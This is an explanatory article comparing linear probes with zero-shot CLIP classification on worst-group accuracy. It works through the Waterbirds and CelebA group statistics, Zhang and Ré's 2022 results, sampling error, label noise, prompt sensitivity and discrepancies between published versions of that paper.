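# Do linear probes on CLIP embeddings have lower worst-group accuracy than zero-shot CLIP?

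## What is compared, and on which data?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021, is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text. Each network is an encoder, which turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Image and text embeddings share one space, so comparing two vectors measures how well an image fits a sentence. This allows two ways of classifying images that take little compute. Zero-shot classification uses a written sentence for each class and assigns each image to the class whose sentence is nearest, so it needs no training images. A linear probe is a linear classifier fitted to the embeddings of labelled images.

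The probe learns from examples of the task and is usually more accurate than the zero-shot classifier over all images. On some benchmarks, though, it is far less accurate on one rare kind of image, such as photographs of blond men. How general this gap is and what causes it depend on details of the two classifiers, the benchmarks and how accuracy is measured.

### Two linear classifiers on one vector

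In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet and the texts that accompanied them. Each training step embeds a batch of 32,768 image-text pairs and compares every image with every text by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two vectors after both are scaled to length 1. Training adjusts the image and text encoders to raise the similarity of the real pairs and lower that of all other pairings, so that the model can pick the right text in the batch for each image and the right image for each text. This training uses no class labels.

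The zero-shot classifier reuses that skill. The user writes a prompt for each class (Radford and colleagues recommend "A photo of a {label}." as a default), the text encoder turns each prompt into a vector, and the image goes to the class with the highest cosine. Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, give the formula for the class probabilities:

softmax(Wᵀu / τ)

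Here u is the image embedding, scaled to length 1. Each column of W is the embedding of one class's prompt, also scaled to length 1. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The temperature τ sets how sharply the probabilities favour the top class, but doesn't change which class that is. The wording of the prompts does affect which class is predicted, sometimes strongly.

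With only two classes, zero-shot CLIP labels an image blond when (w_blond − w_other) · u is above zero. The classifier is therefore a single direction in the embedding space, the difference between the two text embeddings, with a threshold at zero.

A linear probe has the same form. The image encoder stays frozen, and only W is free. Given n training images with embeddings uᵢ and correct classes yᵢ, training looks for the W that minimises the cross-entropy loss

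L(W) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | uᵢ)

where p(yᵢ | uᵢ) is the softmax probability that the probe gives to the correct class. A confident wrong answer costs a great deal, a confident right answer almost nothing. Minimising the plain average of the loss over the training set goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and it is the default way to train nearly any classifier. Every image has the same weight in that average, whatever it shows.

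The two classifiers take the same vector as input and both draw a flat boundary through the same space, but their weights come from different sources. Radford and colleagues describe the zero-shot classifier as a logistic regression whose weights the text encoder generates. The zero-shot formula has no intercept (a constant added to the score of a class), but some probes have one, including those in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026). An intercept lets training shift the boundary towards one class without changing its angle. Zhang and Ré write their probe without one.

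If both classifiers receive the same normalised embedding, the zero-shot weights made from prompts are one of the matrices W that the probe's training can choose. A probe trained to the minimum of L, with no penalty on the weights, therefore cannot have a higher training loss than any zero-shot classifier, whatever the prompt. Radford and colleagues conclude that the probe's accuracy is also a rough upper bound on zero-shot accuracy when the training sets are large enough. Consistent with this, the zero-shot classifier was 10 to 25 points below the probe on most of their datasets and came within 3 points on only five. But the guarantee about loss covers only the average over the training set, so a probe may reach a lower average while having a higher loss than the zero-shot classifier on part of that set.

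### Groups and the two accuracies

Worst-group accuracy requires dividing the images more finely than by class. Most later work follows the scheme that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) set up in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Each image has a class and a spurious attribute, which is a property that correlates with the class in the training data but does not define it, such as the background behind a bird. The property that does define the class, here the bird itself, is the core feature. A group is the set of images that share both a class and a value of the spurious attribute, so two classes and two attribute values make four groups.

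Average accuracy is the share of correct answers over all images. Worst-group accuracy is the share of correct answers in the group where that share is lowest. Zhang and Ré use both measures and call a classifier group-robust when the gap between them is small.

The worst group is the one on which a given classifier has the lowest accuracy. It need not be the smallest group, and it can differ between classifiers. A probe might raise accuracy on the zero-shot classifier's worst group by thirty points, sharply lower it on another, and end up with the same worst-group accuracy.

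### Waterbirds, CelebA and three others

Most of the evidence comes from two datasets that date from the 2010s but are still in regular use. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026), for example, tests its method on both.

Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs in the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset and pasting them onto landscapes from another dataset, Places. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds appear on land.

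CelebA consists of 202,599 photographs of celebrities, each labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. From these, Sagawa and colleagues used "Blond Hair" as the class and "Male" as the spurious attribute.

*Mind the GAP* (2024), a paper on training methods for such data, lists the counts for every group and split. The shares in the third column are calculated from the training counts.

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Validation images | Test images |
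|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: landbird on land | 3,498 | 72.95% | 467 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds: landbird on water | 184 | 3.84% | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds: waterbird on land | 56 | 1.17% | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds: waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.04% | 133 | 642 |
| CelebA: non-blond woman | 71,629 | 44.01% | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| CelebA: non-blond man | 66,874 | 41.08% | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| CelebA: blond woman | 22,880 | 14.06% | 2,874 | 2,480 |
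| CelebA: blond man | 1,387 | 0.85% | 182 | 180 |

The training totals (4,795 and 162,770) and the sizes of the smallest groups (56 and 1,387) match those that Sagawa and colleagues report.

Holstege and colleagues report slightly different training counts for Waterbirds of 3,486, 184, 56 and 1,069, with the same total of 4,795. Their training and validation sets together contain 4,615 landbirds and 1,379 waterbirds, exactly as in the standard version, so they probably split the same birds differently. Some birds must also have a different background, because the standard version has 650 landbirds on water across the two sets and theirs has 231. The backgrounds differ because Sagawa and colleagues deliberately balanced them in the validation set, while Holstege and colleagues kept the training set's skew, which left only 13 validation images of waterbirds on land. This difference hardly matters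 for training a probe, but it may matter more for choosing settings on the validation set, since Sagawa and colleagues warned that tuning on a skewed validation set would be harder and noisier.

Both datasets have class imbalance and group imbalance, which are easy to confuse. Class imbalance means that classes have unequal numbers of images. Waterbirds make up 23% of the Waterbirds training set, and blond people make up 15% of CelebA's. Group imbalance means that groups within a class have unequal numbers of images. Of the 1,113 waterbirds in the Waterbirds training set, 95% are on water, and of the 24,267 blond people in CelebA's, 94% are women.

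The spurious attribute also predicts the label much better on Waterbirds than on CelebA, so an explanation that fits one dataset may not fit the other. On Waterbirds, guessing the bird type from the background alone ("water, therefore waterbird") is right for 95% of the training images. In the CelebA training set, only 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so the best guess from gender alone is "not blond" for everyone. That guess is right 85% of the time, which is no better than guessing without gender. Gender can still cause errors on CelebA, but only in combination with other evidence. For instance, a classifier might label a man blond only if his hair is much lighter than a woman's would need to be.

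Three other benchmarks appear less often. In the version of MetaShift that *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) describes, the task is to tell cats from dogs, and in the training set the cats are mostly indoors and the dogs mostly outdoors. In BREEDS Living-17, the classes are broad animal categories drawn from ImageNet, such as apes, and the groups are the finer kinds within each category, such as gibbons and gorillas. CIFAR-10.02, which Zhang and Ré put together, merges CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2, two collections of small images in the same ten classes, and its groups are the two sources.

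The last two datasets, Living-17 and CIFAR-10.02, have groups but no spurious attribute in the sense above. A gibbon, for example, is a kind of ape. The groups in Living-17 are nearly equal in size, since Zhang and Ré list 1,076 training images for the larger group within a class and 1,009 for the smaller. For CIFAR-10.02 they list 4,039 and 431.

### How the average and the worst group come apart

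Average accuracy is a weighted sum. If group g makes up a share s_g of the images and the classifier gets a fraction a_g of them right, then

average accuracy = Σ s_g · a_g

and a group with a tiny share can hardly move it. Blond men are 1,387 of 162,770 training images, or 0.85%. A classifier that gets 88% of them wrong, which is about what Zhang and Ré measured for one probe, loses 0.88 × 0.85 ≈ 0.75 points of average accuracy. On the test set, where blond men are 180 of 19,962 images, the cost is 0.79 points.

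The two non-blond groups make up 85% of the training set, so one extra point of accuracy on them adds 0.85 points to the average, enough to outweigh misclassifying nearly all the blond men. ERM minimises average loss rather than average error, but it weights the groups in the same proportions, so its objective does little to prevent this trade-off. A classifier that labels every picture "not blond" has 85.1% average accuracy at the training proportions and a worst-group accuracy of zero. High average accuracy on CelebA is therefore weak evidence that a classifier recognises hair colour in men.

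Waterbirds needs one more step, because its test set has different proportions from its training set. Sagawa and colleagues placed half of each kind of test bird on land and half on water, so as to have enough images of the rare combinations to measure. A plain average over that test set would give landbirds on water a weight of 39%, against under 4% in training. They therefore compute the accuracy of each group on the test images and then average the four results with the training shares as weights:

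(3,498·a₁ + 184·a₂ + 56·a₃ + 1,057·a₄) / 4,795

where a₁ to a₄ follow the order of the table. The effect can be large. Take again the rule that looks only at the background. It gets every landbird on land and every waterbird on water right, and all the others wrong. Its reweighted average is 95.0%, its plain average over the test images is 50.0%, and its worst-group accuracy is zero under either convention. Averages on Waterbirds are therefore comparable only between papers that weight them alike. Holstege and colleagues, for one, report an equal-group accuracy, in which each group counts for a quarter, and on that scale the background rule also scores 50%. Worst-group accuracy is free of the problem, since it involves no weights.

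### Sampling error and label noise

Worst-group accuracy can be imprecise because it is measured on a single group, which may have few test images. When a classifier gets a fraction a of n test images right, the standard error of that fraction is √(a(1 − a)/n). CelebA's test set has 180 blond men, so at an accuracy of 50% the standard error is 3.7 points, the 95% interval extends about 7 points either way, and a single photograph changes the accuracy by more than half a point. The smallest groups in the Waterbirds test set have 642 images each, which gives a standard error of 2.0 points at 50%. Sagawa and colleagues report such errors with their results, including 3.7 points for a worst-group accuracy of 47.8% on CelebA and 1.9 points for one of 63.7% on Waterbirds.

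If two classifiers make independent mistakes and both have accuracy near 50%, the standard error of the difference between them is about 5 points on CelebA's blond men and just under 3 on the smallest Waterbirds groups. Two classifiers on the same embeddings will often misclassify the same images, which makes the true standard error smaller. As a rule of thumb, a gap of less than 10 points in CelebA's worst group is hard to distinguish from sampling error on a single test, while a gap of 40 or 60 points is far too large for sampling error to explain.

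The plus-or-minus figures in many results tables measure variation between training runs, not sampling error in the test set. Luo and colleagues report 44.6 ± 0.3% worst-group accuracy on CelebA for a network with ordinary ERM training, where 0.3 is the standard deviation over three runs, all tested on the same images. If the worst group is the 180 blond men, there is also a sampling error of 3.7 points, more than ten times the reported figure. Worst-group accuracy is also biased slightly downward, because the lowest of four noisy accuracies tends to fall below the lowest of the four true ones. This bias matters when several groups have similar accuracies, but hardly at all when one is far below the rest.

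In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people independently label 1,000 random CelebA images. The two disagreed on "Blond Hair" for 101 images and on "Male" for only 23, so they agreed much more often on the spurious attribute than on the class. Their disagreements on "Blond Hair" show how vague the boundary of "blond" is, rather than how many of the dataset's own labels are wrong. For more direct evidence about those labels, Wu and colleagues found 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces in CelebA. In 112 of these pairs, one copy is labeled "blond" and the other is not.

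That is only 2.2% of the pairs, but the contradictions affect a larger share of the "blond" labels than of the others. The duplicates include 1,606 images with the label "blond" and 8,530 without. Each contradictory pair contains one of each, so the contradictions involve 7% of the images labelled "blond" and only 1.3% of the rest. Wu and colleagues estimated error rates for the 12 attributes on which their two annotators agreed at least 95% of the time. They give no error rate for hair colour because agreement on it was lower.

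*Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) reports a broader manual review of 100 random CelebA images, in which 15 were judged mislabelled. That count includes errors in any of the attributes reviewed, and missing "No Beard" tags were a conspicuous problem. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also lists inconsistent and partly inaccurate labels among the difficulties of the blond-hair task.

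Even a small rate of labelling errors could distort the accuracy measured for blond men, because the test set has far more men without the label "blond" (7,535) than with it (180). If, hypothetically, annotators had wrongly labelled one dark-haired man in a hundred as blond, about 75 of those 180 photographs would be mislabelled, and a classifier that correctly answered "not blond" would be marked wrong on each. Such errors lower the highest accuracy that either the probe or the zero-shot classifier can reach, and they favour whichever answers "blond" more readily. To produce a 60-point gap between the two, they would have to affect more than half of the group. The duplicate test shows no sign of that much noise in the "blond" label overall, but it does not separate men from women.

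## What did the first systematic comparison find?

In 2022, Zhang and Ré compared linear probes with zero-shot classifiers on the same CLIP embeddings across a range of benchmarks. The probe had higher average accuracy on every image benchmark. On CelebA, however, its worst-group accuracy with one encoder was 11.9%, compared with 74.0% for the zero-shot classifier. On Waterbirds, whether the probe had higher or lower worst-group accuracy depended on the encoder. On the other image benchmarks, the probe had higher worst-group accuracy.

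### How the comparison worked

Zhang and Ré evaluated eleven pretrained models on nine benchmarks. Seven are versions of CLIP, two are versions of CLOOB (a similar image-text model), and two are GPT-Neo language models, which they used for two text benchmarks. Their main comparison of zero-shot classification with probes uses two CLIP encoders, ResNet-50 and ViT-L/14. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which processes an image through layers of small filters. ViT-L/14 is a larger network, a transformer that cuts the image into square patches and relates them to one another.

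No classifier saw group labels in training, but Zhang and Ré used group labels in the validation set to choose between models. For the probe, they tried several training settings and kept the version with the highest worst-group validation accuracy. They chose the zero-shot classifier's prompt template from several candidates by the same criterion. The probe still scored low on the worst group, so its low scores can't be explained by selection for average accuracy, which might overlook a rare group. A later paper, *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, whose probes start training from the zero-shot weights, also keeps the epoch with the highest worst-group validation accuracy on nearly all its datasets.

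The reported accuracies are means over three training runs with different random seeds. For the ResNet-50 probe, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy between runs was 1.0 point on Waterbirds and 0.3 on CelebA. The zero-shot classifier has no training run, so its figures don't vary.

### Results for two encoders

The table lists worst-group accuracy and then average accuracy, in per cent. The last two columns, calculated from the others, show the change from zero-shot to probe in percentage points.

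| Encoder | Benchmark | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Change, worst group | Change, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Waterbirds | 36.6 / 92.2 | 7.9 / 93.5 | −28.7 | +1.3 |
| ResNet-50 | CelebA | 74.0 / 81.9 | 11.9 / 94.7 | −62.1 | +12.8 |
| ResNet-50 | Living-17 | 6.0 / 86.7 | 53.3 / 90.8 | +47.3 | +4.1 |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10.02 | 39.1 / 69.9 | 51.3 / 77.7 | +12.2 | +7.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds | 25.7 / 87.3 | 65.9 / 97.6 | +40.2 | +10.3 |
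| ViT-L/14 | CelebA | 62.1 / 71.9 | 28.3 / 94.7 | −33.8 | +22.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | Living-17 | 4.0 / 86.6 | 84.0 / 98.6 | +80.0 | +12.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | CIFAR-10.02 | 72.0 / 93.2 | 87.5 / 96.1 | +15.5 | +2.9 |

The probe's worst-group accuracy is lower than the zero-shot classifier's in three of the four rows for Waterbirds and CelebA. In the fourth, Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, it is 40.2 points higher. It is also higher in all four rows for Living-17 and CIFAR-10.02. The probe's average accuracy is higher in all eight rows.

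On CelebA, the group on which the ResNet-50 probe had only 11.9% accuracy must have been blond men. The same accuracy on blond women would have lowered the average by about 11 points, so the average could not have reached 94.7%. The non-blond groups are larger, so they would have lowered it even more. The same reasoning applies to ViT-L/14.

Blond men may not be the zero-shot classifier's worst group, but its accuracy on them was at least its worst-group accuracy, which was 74.0% with ResNet-50 and 62.1% with ViT-L/14. Accuracy on blond men therefore fell by at least 62.1 points with ResNet-50 and at least 33.8 points with ViT-L/14. Both drops are far larger than sampling error could explain.

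The averages also help to explain why training would favour this exchange. A classifier that answers "not blond" to every CelebA test image is right 86.7% of the time, while zero-shot CLIP was right 81.9% of the time with ResNet-50 and 71.9% with ViT-L/14. With ResNet-50, it got at least 74.0% of each blond group right, so most of its errors must be on people who are not blond. It must have labelled at least 17% of the people who were not blond as blond with ResNet-50, and at least 26% with ViT-L/14.

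The probe corrected most of these mistakes. With ResNet-50, average accuracy rose by 12.8 points, or about 2,550 more correct answers on the 19,962 test images, but the probe got at least 112 fewer photographs of blond men right. ERM favors this trade because it minimizes average training loss. A better classifier might have made the same gain without losing accuracy on blond men.

The Waterbirds averages must be weighted by each group's share of the training set, because the probe's reported average of 93.5% is too high to be a plain average over the test images. Each of the smallest groups makes up 11% of those images, so a probe with 7.9% accuracy on one of them could average at most 89.8%.

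If the zero-shot averages use the same weights, both classifiers were least accurate on birds whose background does not match. If the worst group had been either of the two large groups, accuracies as low as those in the table would have pulled the averages well below the reported values. So zero-shot CLIP had trouble with mismatched backgrounds even without training on Waterbirds. On CelebA, by contrast, the gap between zero-shot CLIP's average and worst-group accuracy was under 10 points with both encoders.

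The ResNet-50 probe has poor accuracy even on average. Guessing the bird from the background alone scores 95.0% with the same group weights, 1.5 points more than the probe. Zhang and Ré got much better results from the same embeddings and class labels by training an adapter, a small two-layer network, which reached 96.0% on average and 60.8% on the worst group. The probe's low score may therefore be due as much to how it was fitted as to the limits of linear classifiers.

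Switching the encoder from ResNet-50 to ViT-L/14 raised the probe's worst-group accuracy and lowered the zero-shot classifier's on both datasets. On Waterbirds, the probe gained 58.0 points and the zero-shot classifier lost 10.9, which put the probe ahead. On CelebA, the probe gained 16.4 points and the zero-shot classifier lost 11.9, but the probe was still less accurate.

The probe beats zero-shot on Waterbirds partly because the zero-shot result is weak, though that isn't the main reason. Zhang and Ré also tested three other CLIP encoders zero-shot and measured worst-group accuracies of 33.6% (ResNet-101), 47.0% (ViT-B/32) and 34.0% (ViT-B/16). ViT-L/14 has the lowest zero-shot accuracy of the five, at 25.7%, but its probe reaches 65.9%, well above the best zero-shot result among them. The two encoders in the main comparison differ in both architecture and size, so these results don't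 show which of those differences matters.

The table's largest rise in worst-group accuracy, 80 points on Living-17, probably came from poorly fitting class names. The zero-shot classifier got about 87% of all images right but almost none in its worst group, which suggests that the name of a broad class fits some of its finer kinds badly. For example, the text embedding for "ape" might lie far from the image embeddings of one kind of ape. The probe can learn from the class labels where such images belong. Prompts that named the groups also helped, raising zero-shot worst-group accuracy from 6.0% to 30.0% with ResNet-50 and from 4.0% to 48.0% with ViT-L/14.

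The worst-group figures for Living-17 are imprecise. The zero-shot figures are all multiples of 2%, which is consistent with test groups of 50 images. Accuracy measured on 50 images has a standard error of about 7 points when it is near 50%. Rises of 47 and 80 points are much larger than that error.

### The remaining benchmarks

A preprint of the paper reports five more comparisons in its appendix. Three use CLIP ResNet-50. Nonliving-26 resembles Living-17, but its categories are objects. CIFAR-10.001 merges CIFAR-10 with another small collection, CIFAR-10.1. In FMoW-WILDS, the classifier must sort satellite photographs into 62 types of building or land use. Its groups are five regions of the world.

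The other two benchmarks use text, with embeddings from the larger of the two GPT-Neo models. The task in Amazon-WILDS is to predict whether a product review is positive, and the groups are product categories. The task in CivilComments-WILDS is to predict whether an online comment is toxic, and the groups depend on which demographic identities the comment mentions.

| Benchmark | Zero-shot, worst group / average | Linear probe, worst group / average | Change, worst group |
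|---|---|---|---|
| Nonliving-26 | 6.0 / 72.3 | 32.0 / 82.3 | +26.0 |
| CIFAR-10.001 | 31.4 / 69.8 | 44.0 / 75.2 | +12.6 |
| FMoW-WILDS | 10.5 / 13.2 | 21.6 / 24.1 | +11.1 |
| Amazon-WILDS (text) | 79.4 / 86.7 | 87.2 / 93.3 | +7.8 |
| CivilComments-WILDS (text) | 16.0 / 74.8 | 46.7 / 51.2 | +30.7 |

The probe raised worst-group accuracy on all five. With ResNet-50 for images and GPT-Neo for text, it did so on seven of the nine benchmarks and lowered it on two, Waterbirds and CelebA. Both have a spurious attribute and at least one class with a rare group. In CelebA the rare group is blond men, and in Waterbirds each class has a rare group of birds on mismatched backgrounds. On the satellite benchmark, the probe is still useless as a classifier despite the rise, since even its average accuracy is only 24.1%.

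The probe's average accuracy fell only on CivilComments, where it dropped by 23.6 points, the reverse of the CelebA result. Selecting probes by worst-group accuracy can therefore produce one with a poor average if it does better on the worst group. On CelebA, the same selection rule still produced a probe with only 11.9% accuracy on blond men, so probably none of the settings tried did much better on that group.

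Zhang and Ré write that probes and adapters can help a great deal when groups are balanced, but can do harm when minority groups are rare. Their own data only partly fit this explanation. In CIFAR-10.02, the larger group has about nine times as many images as the smaller, yet the probe improved worst-group accuracy with both encoders. On Waterbirds, the probe lowered worst-group accuracy by 28.7 points with ResNet-50 and raised it by 40.2 points with the other encoder, although the group sizes were the same. Their overview of outcomes lists Waterbirds as a case in which the probe does not improve robustness, but that is true only for ResNet-50.

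Living-17, the preprint's example of balanced data, may also not be balanced. The original benchmark tests classifiers on kinds of animal that are absent from training. According to the preprint, the adapted version adds 5% of the images of each such kind to the training data and includes these kinds in the worst-group evaluation. They should therefore be far rarer in training than the original kinds, but the listed group sizes, 1,076 and 1,009, are nearly equal. If the listed sizes exclude the added kinds, the large rise on Living-17 happened despite an imbalance.

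### Do distances between groups explain the drop?

Zhang and Ré give a geometric explanation for poor worst-group accuracy. If the zero-shot classifier is accurate on most of a class but not on one of its groups, most of the class's images lie near the correct text embedding and that group's images lie farther from it. So images of the same class can be far apart in the embedding space.

An adapter transforms each image embedding and is trained to move it towards the text embedding of the correct class. Even so, the adapter also had low worst-group accuracy on CelebA (36.1% with ResNet-50), so Zhang and Ré suspected that the embeddings of different groups in a class remained far apart after training.

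They tested this with two measurements on pairs of images that share a class but belong to different groups. One is the average cosine similarity of the pairs. The other is the alignment loss, which is their average Euclidean distance:

L_align = average of ‖f(u) − f(u′)‖ over all such pairs (u, u′)

Here u and u′ are the CLIP embeddings of the two images, and f is the adapter. Leaving f out gives the distance between the original embeddings. Distance and cosine similarity carry much the same information. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2cos(u, u′), so a higher similarity means a shorter distance.

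The alignment loss comes from earlier theory in *Correct-N-Contrast*, where Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues proved an upper bound on the gap between the worst-group loss and the average loss within a class. The bound grows with the alignment loss and with the network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input.

Zhang and Ré measured similarity and distance between the groups of a class for several CLIP encoders, with and without a trained adapter. Worst-group accuracy was higher when similarity was higher and distances were shorter. On CelebA, the ordinary adapter did not bring the groups closer together. They proposed a contrastive adapter, which adds a loss term that directly pulls the groups together.

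This is reasonable evidence about adapters, but it cannot explain why a linear probe does worse than the zero-shot classifier, because a probe doesn't change the embeddings. On CelebA with ResNet-50, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy is 7.9 points for the zero-shot classifier and 82.8 for the probe. The embeddings of blond men and blond women are equally far apart in both cases, so the drop must come from the classifier's weights.

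A little algebra makes the point clearer. Let w · u be a classifier's score for "blond". If μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean embeddings of blond women and blond men, their average scores differ by

w · (μ₁ − μ₂) = ‖w‖ · ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and the line that joins the two means. The distance ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖ is a property of the encoder. The angle depends on the classifier. If w is at right angles to the line between the means, the two groups get the same average score however far apart they lie. A large distance therefore makes unequal treatment possible without making it happen, which is also why an upper bound on the gap cannot show that the gap will be large.

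A classifier can also have low accuracy on a group for reasons other than a difference in average score. If it rarely answers "blond" for anyone, it could miss most blond men even if their scores were only slightly lower than blond women's. The distances don't distinguish this case from one in which the probe gives more weight to gender.

They also leave open whether the embeddings contain enough information to classify every group. Zhang and Ré conclude that they often do, because adapters improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks without changing the encoder. CelebA gives more direct evidence, because the probe could have learned the zero-shot weights, which with ResNet-50 classified at least 74.0% of every group correctly. A linear boundary on these embeddings can therefore be much more accurate for blond men than the trained probe was. More recent work also suggests that the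 training objective matters. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* trains linear probes to minimise an error that weights groups equally, and it reports higher worst-group accuracy than earlier methods that use no group labels in training.

### Errors and differences between versions

The paper appeared as a workshop abstract, a preprint and a final version in the NeurIPS proceedings. The zero-shot and probe accuracies in the main table are the same in the preprint and the final version. But several numbers in the text don't match that table, so anyone who quotes the abstract or introduction may get the size of the effect wrong.

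The most misleading error is in the introduction, where Zhang and Ré write that probes and adapters reduce worst-group accuracy by up to 37.9 points and widen its gap to average accuracy by up to 74.9 points. Both figures are for CelebA with ResNet-50, but the first is for the adapter and the second is for the probe. The probe lost 62.1 points of worst-group accuracy, as they correctly report in their results section. The preprint's abstract has a similar problem, since its example of harm on CelebA, a gap that widened by 50.1 points, is also for the adapter. The final abstract omits that number.

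Other slips are smaller:

- The introduction gives 50.2 points as the largest reduction of the gap. That number is the adapter's increase on CelebA. The largest reduction for ResNet-50 is the adapter's 57.4 points on Living-17, which the results section misprints as 54.7.
- The abstract gives 80.7 points as the largest zero-shot gap, and the introduction adds a lowest worst-group accuracy of 6.0%. Both come from Living-17 with ResNet-50. The main table has a more extreme case, ViT-L/14 on the same benchmark, with a gap of 82.6 points and a worst group at 4.0%.
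- In the preprint, the main table and the appendix swap the Waterbirds results of two group-balanced probes (63.9% and 51.3%).

The workshop abstract differs only in the gains reported for the contrastive adapter. In it, Zhang and Ré reported that the adapter improved worst-group accuracy over zero-shot by 16.0 to 56.0 points. In later versions, they gave the range as 8.5 to 56.0 points.

The main table and the preprint's appendix report different zero-shot results for ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. The main table gives 36.6% worst-group accuracy and 92.2% average accuracy, while the appendix gives 49.8% and 91.0%. The probe's figures are the same in both places, so its worst-group accuracy is either 28.7 or 41.9 points lower than zero-shot CLIP's.

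Some evidence suggests that the 49.8% is a real zero-shot result and not a misprint. The main table lists the same pair of numbers, 49.8 and 91.0, for WiSE-FT, which mixes the weights of the probe and the zero-shot classifier. The mixtures range from pure probe to pure zero-shot, and validation accuracy determines which one is used. The preprint also reports that no mixture beat the zero-shot classifier on Waterbirds. This would be consistent with the selected mixture being the zero-shot classifier itself, with a score of 49.8%. If the zero-shot classifier had scored 36.6%, WiSE-FT would have beaten it.

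The two zero-shot results come from the same encoder and test images, so they most likely differ because the prompt changed. If so, changing the wording moved worst-group accuracy by 13.2 points, nearly half the drop that the main table implies.

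## How much does the zero-shot figure depend on the prompt?

Other papers report much larger differences than these 13 points. For CLIP ViT-L/14 on CelebA, published zero-shot worst-group accuracies range from 27% to 80%. The size of the drop from zero-shot to probe therefore depends on which zero-shot figure is used, and in one case that choice determines whether the probe scores lower or higher than zero-shot.

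### Zero-shot results for the same encoders

*Project-Probe-Aggregate* uses one template per dataset. *Clarify* (2024), a paper on correcting models with natural language, compares prompts that name only the class with prompts that name the group. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (Kim, Mo and colleagues, 2023) starts from "a photo of a [class]."

*SAGE: Spuriousness-Aware Guided Prompt Exploration for Mitigating Multimodal Bias* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a standard zero-shot classifier and two other baselines, one averaging the scores from 80 templates and the other using a random template and averaging the results of three draws. Its method is unrelated to the SAGE of Luo and colleagues.

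The table lists worst-group accuracy and then average accuracy, in per cent.

| Zero-shot baseline | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Ré | 36.6 / 92.2 | 25.7 / 87.3 | 74.0 / 81.9 | 62.1 / 71.9 |
| *Project-Probe-Aggregate* | 54.2 / 92.4 | 26.5 / 88.2 | 55.0 / 88.0 | 27.0 / 85.9 |
| Kim and colleagues | 50.3 / 72.7 | – | 76.2 / 85.2 | – |
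| *Clarify* | – | 27.3 / 88.7 | – | 74.3 / 80.6 |
| Ye and colleagues, standard | 41.0 / 88.7 | 27.6 / 88.6 | 75.2 / 81.6 | 74.0 / 80.5 |
| Ye and colleagues, 80 templates | 48.4 / 92.7 | 33.3 / 93.2 | 70.5 / 79.1 | 75.5 / 82.0 |
| Ye and colleagues, random template | 45.8 / 87.3 | 39.6 / 92.1 | 68.1 / 75.3 | 80.4 / 82.8 |

Zhang and Ré's probes had worst-group accuracies of 7.9%, 65.9%, 11.9% and 28.3% in these four settings. In three of the four, the choice of zero-shot baseline doesn't change whether the probe scores higher or lower. The ResNet-50 probe is below every baseline, by at least 28.7 points on Waterbirds and 43.1 on CelebA. The ViT-L/14 probe on Waterbirds is above every baseline, by at least 26.3 points. The choice matters only for ViT-L/14 on CelebA, where the probe is 34 to 52 points below five of the six baselines and 1.3 points above the sixth, from *Project-Probe-Aggregate*.

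That one reversal comes entirely from the zero-shot baseline. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* reports the same probe results as Zhang and Ré for these four settings, in both worst-group and average accuracy, so they are almost certainly copied. Its zero-shot results for three other encoders (ResNet-101, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16) also match Zhang and Ré's exactly, but those for ResNet-50 and ViT-L/14 do not. Comparing zero-shot accuracy across encoders within that paper therefore probably mixes results from two sets of prompts.

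The papers also use different templates. Some use a single template and others average many, and they choose templates by different rules. They may also compute average accuracy differently. Kim and colleagues' average of 72.7% on Waterbirds is 14 to 20 points below the other ResNet-50 averages, which would make sense if it is a plain average over the test images, half of which show birds on mismatched backgrounds.

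### Which group is the worst?

Two worst-group accuracies can describe different failures if they come from different groups. Group sizes help identify which group a figure comes from, because accuracy on n images must be a whole number divided by n. This works well for zero-shot classifiers because their accuracies are not averaged over training runs.

Blond men were the probe's worst group, but not the zero-shot classifier's, with either encoder. Zhang and Ré report zero-shot worst-group accuracies of 74.0% for ResNet-50 and 62.1% for ViT-L/14. CelebA's test set has 180 blond men, so the nearest possible accuracies on them are 73.9% and 74.4% for ResNet-50, and 61.7% and 62.2% for ViT-L/14. Zero-shot accuracy on blond men must therefore have been higher than the worst-group figures, so the probe lost even more accuracy on them than the drops of 62.1 points (ResNet-50) and 33.8 points (ViT-L/14)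 suggest.

The averages don't show which of the other three groups was the worst. It was probably one of the non-blond groups, since most of the zero-shot errors were on people who are not blond. If so, the two worst-group accuracies result from opposite mistakes: the zero-shot classifier labels too many non-blond people as blond, and the probe labels too many blond men as not blond.

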